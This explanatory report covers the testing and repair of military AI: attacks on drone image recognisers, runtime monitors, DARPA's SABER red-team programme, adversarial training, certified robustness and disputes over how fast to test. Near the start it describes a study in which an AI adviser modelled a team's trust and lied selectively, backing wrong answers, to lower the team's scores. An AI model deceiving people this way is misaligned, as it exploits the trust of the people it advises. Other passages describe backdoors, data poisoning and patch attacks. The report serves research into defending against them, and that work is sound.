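Nobody was trying to deceive the Patriot crews, and the wrong advice in the aircraft surveys was random. An enemy, however, could choose when to make an AI component give a wrong answer, perhaps after operators had come to trust it. The National Academies committee found (Finding 5-3) that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood".

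*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on 25 teams of three university students. Each team answered 25 trivia questions with an AI adviser. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. They then saw the correct answer, so they could learn whom to trust.

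For the first ten rounds, the adviser was honest and right 75% of the time. In the last 15 rounds, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. If the team's best player had answered wrongly when it lied, it backed that player's answer, which made the lie more convincing. Between lies, it gave correct answers to preserve its influence.

The researchers tried two versions of the attack. One predicted trust with a neural network fitted to data from earlier games. It lowered the scores of its 13 teams, and an effect that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The other used a simpler psychological model, and its effect on 12 teams could have been due to chance. Teams learned to distrust the AI only after it had lost them points, and they did not learn to rely more on their best player.

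A military team might be slower to notice, because it seldom learns within a minute whether an answer was right. But the attack would also be harder for the enemy, because an intruder in a headquarters network would seldom know the correct answers or how each person had performed, as this adviser did. Adding another AI to judge the adviser may not help much. When the researchers gave four language models the same histories and asked them to divide the points, the models' scores also fell under attack.

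Research on attacks still concentrates on the model, but a smaller, growing body of work examines the people who use it, according to *When AI Persuades* (2026). That study looks at explanations that make a wrong answer sound convincing. An intruder might use one to persuade an officer to accept a false target that the officer would not have accepted from a label alone.

Military testing has the same imbalance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that it has concentrated on the machine and neglected how operators work with it. The Department of Defense guidebook for test teams now includes "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's reliability, among the things to test. In the US Air Force's DASH 2 trial, AI recommended more courses of action than people did, more quickly and with comparable accuracy, according to the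 Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Such a result shows the benefit of working with AI when nobody is attacking it, but is little help in predicting how the same operators would respond if an enemy had corrupted one recommendation in 50.

Finding 5-3 is therefore only partly out of date. Researchers have shown that a hostile adviser can harm a team of students, but there appears to be no public experiment in which trained military operators used a targeting system under attack.

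### After the alarm

Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan before deployment how to respond to an alert, including what the system does immediately, how people assess the alert and how they fix the cause. The system's immediate options are to stop, fall back to a simpler mode or hand control to a person.

Stopping can be dangerous in combat, though it is often the safest choice for civilian systems such as driverless cars, which can pull over. A drone that hovers while its software recovers is an easy target, and one that lands may let the enemy capture its model weights. An air-defence battery that stops leaves the people it was protecting undefended.

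The deaths in the two kinds of Patriot failure give a rough idea of the dilemma. The missile that got through in 1991 killed 28 people, and the Tornado carried two. Let p be the chance that an object is a real missile, and suppose that the Patriot always hits. Firing then costs fewer lives on average if:

28p > 2(1 − p), so p > 1/15, or about 7%

The exact threshold means little, since most missiles do not kill 28 people, but it shows why a crew might reasonably fire at something that is probably not a missile. It also shows why a monitor that blocked every doubtful shot could cause more deaths than it prevented. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic design.

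A short delay can be better than either firing or stopping. If there is a minute to decide, the software could keep tracking the object for 20 seconds and then check its classification again. That might have saved the Tornado, but against a real missile it would use up time the crew might need for a second shot.

A system that is partly out of action can stay useful by switching to a simpler mode. *Software-Defined Defence*, a German white paper (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), describes runtime monitoring as a way to make systems lose ability gradually instead of failing outright. For example, a drone whose recogniser raises an alarm could stop searching for new targets but keep following a vehicle that its pilot had already chosen. The simpler mode must not share the original weakness. If the main recogniser was trained on summer images, a smaller one trained on the same images would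 be a poor replacement in snow.

The National Academies committee also suggested that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, which would presumably stay unused until a war so that the enemy could not prepare against them. It recommended research into keeping systems working under attack, with direct human intervention if necessary.

An enemy may want to set off the monitor's alarm. If stripes painted on a truck make a drone's monitor shut down its recogniser, the enemy has disabled the recogniser even if the stripes would not have fooled it. Designers can limit the damage by narrowing the response, so that an alarm about one object stops the drone from attacking that object but not from reporting others.

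Handing control to a person requires a working radio link and enough time, and jamming may cut the link just when a handover is needed. The person must also understand the situation, and an operator who supervises several drones may need the first few seconds to work out which one has a problem and where it is heading.

Operators' skills fade when a machine usually does the work. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing after the 2003 shootdowns said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with surprises. Operators who have practised only with a working system will have to learn to manage without it during an attack.

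## Testing before deployment and repair afterwards

Crews can practise handling an AI component's failures only if someone has already found them. Armed forces look for these failures in stages, starting with the model alone on a developer's computer and ending with the whole system in field conditions.

### From held-out data to field trials

Before training a model to recognise trucks, developers set aside some of their labelled images for testing. The model never trains on these held-out images, so its results on them show whether it has learned to recognise trucks in general. It might find 95% of the trucks in its training images but only 70% in the held-out ones, and the 70% is the better guide to its performance in the field. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so developers need to hold out whole flights. If they put one frame in the training set and the next in the test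 set, the test will mostly measure how well the model remembers its training images.

The National Academies committee wanted developers to isolate test data from possible enemies. An enemy who alters the data could stop testers from trying an important scenario, and one who reads it could work out how to make the system fail.

Engineers then connect the model to the drone's camera, computer and other software. A recogniser that found 70% of trucks in stored images may find fewer if the drone's software shrinks the frames differently. The committee also wanted software engineers and data scientists to check together at this stage that an enemy could not reach the model through these connections.

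In developmental testing, engineers check the system against its requirements and vary the weather, background and noise to find out where it stops working. In operational testing, military users operate the system in realistic conditions. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, the director of operational testing evaluates whether the autonomous weapons that office oversees have met testing standards in such conditions, including possible enemy action.

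A system that passes one stage of testing may fail the next. An AI pilot developed for DARPA easily beat a human in simulated dogfights. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft, this time with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security as saying that the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation made the test pilots end the tests.

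Simulation is still a cheap way to find situations worth testing in the field. OpenSBT, a tool for testing driverless cars, runs scenarios, scores each one by how close the car came to a collision, and uses the scores to search for more dangerous ones. *White paper* (2026), which proposes military uses for civilian research, suggests using the same search for other goals, such as finding the kind of jamming that most disrupts a drone's navigation.

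Red teams, which attack a system with permission, look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. The committee wanted them to work closely with testers, because testers can check only for attacks they know about. Hidden triggers are too numerous to try one by one, so the committee also suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and see whether the runtime monitor detects that the model has started to fail. Passing this test shows that the monitor works, but the model may still have other backdoors.

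### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a drone finds its target in all 300 trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a drone that fails rarely may get through 300 trials by luck. If p is the chance of failure in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is:

(1 − p)^300

At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A drone that fails 1% of the time would therefore have a clean record in fewer than one in 20 such tests. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record supports with 95% confidence:

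p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The number needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to 1.6%.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 270 of the flights were in clear weather and 30 in fog, the record supports a failure rate below about 1% for that mixture. For fog alone, the 30 flights support only a rate below about 10%. If no flights were in snow, the record gives no limit for snow. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 frames from one flight may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

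The calculation is even less useful against an enemy. If one paint pattern in 1,000 hides a truck from the drone's recogniser, testers who try 300 random patterns have a 74% chance of finding none that work. They would correctly report that random patterns rarely work, but an enemy who found one that did could paint it on every truck. Random trials therefore cannot replace a red team that searches for the worst case.

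### The Pentagon's guidebook and a British directive

According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Models are sensitive to small changes in their input, they depend on their training data in complicated ways, and developers alter them often. Test teams therefore have trouble generalising from one result to another.

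The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, so that they can influence the choice of data and help write testable requirements. An example is "finds at least 70% of trucks from 100 metres in light rain, with precision of at least 85%", rather than "recognises vehicles reliably". The guidebook also recommends using test results to help plan how units will use the system. If a recogniser fails in fog, for example, commanders could forbid its use in fog instead of waiting for a better model.

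Another recommendation is to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property. A proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, rather than the single case covered by a trial. For example, engineers could prove that a watchdog program always stops a drone from leaving a permitted area, even if they could prove nothing comparable about the drone's neural network.

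The guidebook does not cover AI that follows only human-written rules, because ordinary software tests are enough for such systems. It also leaves problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions, although the Pentagon opened its portal for language models ten months after the guidebook appeared.

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which its Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that British defence organisations must follow, whereas the American guidebook offers advice. The directive covers AI from development to use and requires major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. It is therefore more useful than the American guidebook for establishing who is accountable for an untested model, but less useful for planning the test.

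### DARPA's SABER programme

Pentagon red teams have an established procedure for attacking computer networks, but Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told potential contractors that they had none for AI-enabled battlefield systems. The Pentagon also lacked suitable test ranges, tools and guidelines for certifying the teams. SABER is meant to build a red team and a process that others can copy.

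Most earlier attacks on AI models took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the results may not reflect how well such attacks would work in military operations. DARPA's SABER program combines physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks computed to make the model fail. Its red team might, for instance, break into a camera to corrupt its images or place a physical patch in the camera's view. Bastian lists eight points of attack, starting with the landscape captured in training images and ending with the answers the model gives in use.

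SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages, which together last 24 months.

| Stage | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Plan the programme and its experiments |
| First exercise | 9 months | Attack a self-driving ground vehicle |
| Second exercise | 9 months | Attack an autonomous drone |
| Wrap-up | 2 months | Write down the methods and lessons |

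Each exercise includes four experiments of at least a week. The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. The drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission while the team tries to make it fail.

Testing the two vehicles exposes different weaknesses. The ground vehicle has several kinds of sensor, possibly including cameras, radar and a laser scanner, while the drone may have only an ordinary camera and a thermal one. A question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) identifies the ground vehicle with RACER, an earlier DARPA project. DARPA says RACER's software can drive off-road without satellite navigation or a map of the route, so jamming the satellite signal alone would probably not stop the vehicle.

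The red team will receive different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none. This could help settle the dispute over whether attacks on AI are practical without access to the model. DARPA also plans to test data poisoning, but does not guarantee that the developers will train on the data the red team plants.

SABER's main measure of the red team is:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

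P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.6, C at 0.4 and equal weights:

R = 1 / ((0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3) = 2

By the last experiment of each exercise, the programme aims to raise R by 40% from its starting value, which here means 2.8. The team could reach that by cutting both time and cost by about 43%, without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheap attacks deserve a higher score because an enemy can use more of them, but a commander who wants to know how far an attack would slow the convoy needs P on its own.

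No results from the field tests appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise will last until early 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. Even then, the results may not become public, because participants need a secret-level clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

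The programme excludes language models. It aims to find weaknesses rather than fix them, although the red team will share what it learns with the developers.

### Adversarial training

Developers can make a model harder to deceive by training it on attacks. In adversarial training, software takes a batch of training pictures and calculates the small changes that most increase the model's error. It then trains the model to give the right answers for the altered pictures, and repeats the process with the new weights. With w for the weights, and the other symbols as in the earlier formula for an attack, developers look for:

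the w that minimises the average of [the largest L(x + d, y) with no pixel changing by more than ε]

Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT showed in 2017 how much this could help. They used small pictures in ten categories and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. A 2024 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues did much better with a far larger network and many artificially generated training pictures.

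| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Madry, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson, adversarial training | 93.7% | 73.7% |

In Madry's test, adversarial training gained 42.3 percentage points under attack and cost 7.9 on ordinary pictures. If a is the share of pictures that the enemy has altered, the gain outweighs the loss when:

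42.3a > 7.9(1 − a), so a > about 16%

A drone that rarely meets such an attack would make more mistakes after this training than before. An army might still accept the extra mistakes if the attacked pictures, such as those of air-defence launchers, mattered most. The 2024 model shows that developers can reduce the loss of accuracy, but the extra computing it needed would be a problem for a small drone.

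Adversarial training also makes each repair slower. If each attack takes seven steps to calculate, training takes roughly eight times as long. The National Academies committee added that too much of this training could help an enemy work out from the finished model which attacks its developers had prepared for.

The figures fit the trade-off between robustness and performance in the committee's Finding 5-2, although the loss was much smaller in 2024 than in 2017. The committee also found standard test pictures inadequate for simulating attacks in the field. Small pictures of cats and lorries do not resemble drone video or radar images. There appears to be no public measurement of the trade-off for a fielded military recogniser. The committee recommended that the Air Force measure it for both known and new attacks.

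Good evidence supports the finding's warning about new attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading AI conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly with attacks designed to defeat them. Madry's method was one of the two that held up, but only against the kind of change it was built for. A model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel has not been trained on zebra stripes, which change some pixels by far more than 8 steps.

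### Certified robustness

Certified robustness relies on a mathematical proof, rather than practice against attacks, to guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size to a particular picture can alter the model's answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within those limits.

PatchCleanser, published by Chong Xiang and colleagues in 2022, gives such a guarantee against a patch. The software masks part of the picture, has the model label the result, and repeats this with the mask in other positions, chosen so that at least one mask completely hides any patch of the expected size. If all the labels agree, the software accepts that label. If a few disagree, it adds a second mask, in every position in turn, to each picture that produced a dissenting label. If a dissenting label stays the same wherever the second mask goes, the first mask probably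 hid the patch, so the software accepts that label. If no dissenting label passes this check, the software keeps the majority's label.

PatchCleanser can guarantee the right label for a picture against a patch attack if the model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, that means checking 36 single masks and 630 pairs, or 666 versions of each picture. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, about one percentage point less than the unprotected model. It could guarantee the right label for 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image.

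Protection against small changes anywhere in a picture has reduced accuracy more. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) added random noise to many copies of a picture and used the most common answer. Accuracy on the same 1,000 categories fell from about 76% to 67%, and the method could guarantee 49% of answers. The guarantee covered only tiny changes, equal to about a third of one brightness step per pixel when spread evenly over the picture.

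The National Academies committee listed much the same problems with certified robustness: the methods work only in restricted cases, tend to reduce performance and often need a lot of computing. It still considered the approach promising because newer methods lose less accuracy.

Neither guarantee would help much with a striped truck. The paint changes pixels by more than the noise method allows, and a mask large enough to hide the paint would hide the truck as well. PatchCleanser is better suited to a patch on part of a large, clear object. Neither guarantee covers snow or fog, because they change the whole picture.

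### Repairing a fielded model

If stripes on trucks defeat a drone's image recogniser in the field, its developers first need pictures of striped trucks. People then label the pictures, the developers retrain the model, testers check the result, and the army sends the updated model to the drones. The whole process can take much longer than the retraining alone.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Collect 10,000 pictures | 3 days |
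| Label them, with 20 people taking a minute per picture | 1 day |
| Retrain the model | 1 day |
| Fly 300 trials, at 50 a day | 6 days |
| Deliver the update to units | 2 days |

A computer twice as fast would shorten this 13-day repair by only half a day. Cutting the trials from 300 to 100 would save four days, but with no failures, the trials would then support the claim that the failure rate is below 3% instead of below 1%.

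The best-known measured improvement comes from Project AMMO, in which the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit worked on models that help underwater drones find mines. New tools for managing data, training and updates reportedly cut the time for an update from about six months to days. This large gain may not carry over to attack drones, partly because sonar images of the seabed differ from drone video. Updates may also be harder to deliver, since an underwater drone normally returns to a ship that can install them, while attack drones may be scattered among hundreds of units. In 1991, corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran after the programmers had finished it.

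When testers repeat their old tests after retraining, small samples can mislead them. Suppose the old model found 70 of 100 green trucks and the new one finds 62 of another 100. That difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 trucks in each sample, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the new model is worse at finding them. Stored pictures make this check easy, but they cannot show how the update behaves on the drone itself.

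An army can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a few drones first and keeping the old version available. Browne and Bailey say that model version control and monitoring after deployment should count towards a system's readiness, because a model that was ready when it arrived can stop being ready after retraining.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years". He said an army at war could not send every update to a central test facility, and suggested training specialists to test AI in their own units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A unit can test in the weather and terrain it faces. But if it has time for only 30 flights, completing them all without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Testing within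 units would therefore work best as a supplement to larger tests elsewhere.

### The dispute over speed

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Officials from the office were among the partners in SABER, according to SIGNAL Media.

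The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January went further. It calls for the armed forces to receive the latest AI models within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks".

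The board can't waive the US legal requirement that major weapon programmes complete operational testing before full production. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is a policy and not a law, so its test requirements appear to have less protection.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does call for fast adoption, but it also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. He and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review.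 The memorandum also provides for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

The memorandum also affects repairs, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects units from unexpected updates but could delay urgent ones.

The strategy's argument for speed is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its writers want units to report problems within days and developers to send updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The repainted trucks show why this can be reasonable. Suppose the old model finds 40 of 100 striped trucks, and an untested update has a 90% chance of finding 70 and a 10% chance of finding only 20:

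0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65

On average, the untested update finds 25 more trucks, which would get through if the army waited weeks for a full test. But this calculation leaves out false detections, and the update might label school buses as trucks. An army can accept a small risk of missing trucks more easily than the same risk of attacking a bus.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many old barriers, but argue that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They warn that operators will learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has studied and may then stop using it, so rushed testing could slow adoption. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for showing the strategy's first projects. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a basic requirement into something officials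 can negotiate away.

Part of this criticism is overstated. Kane and Chaudhry write that the June memorandum requires deploying new models within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. They also complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable. It does assign named officials to write test methods, but it doesn't specify who will check each system or with what staff.

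Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. Software can put thousands of questions to a language model in a day, so a month allows plenty of automated testing. But if testers can manage 100 realistic trials a day with military users, they need all 30 days to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and each new release requires new trials. The target is also hardest to defend for the newest commercial models, to which the strategy mainly applies it. Most of these are generative, and the 2025 guidebook left generative models for later, while SABER excludes them.

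Shanahan supports frequent updates because an AI system not updated in wartime will become outdated, but he also warns that fear of losing to China could lead the Pentagon to skimp on testing. Wallin proposes testing different systems differently. He argues that a program that handles personnel records should not have to pass the tests for a weapon, and he worries that treating them alike would slow everything down. The January strategy sets one 30-day target for the latest models, whether staff use them to draft letters or to plan strikes.
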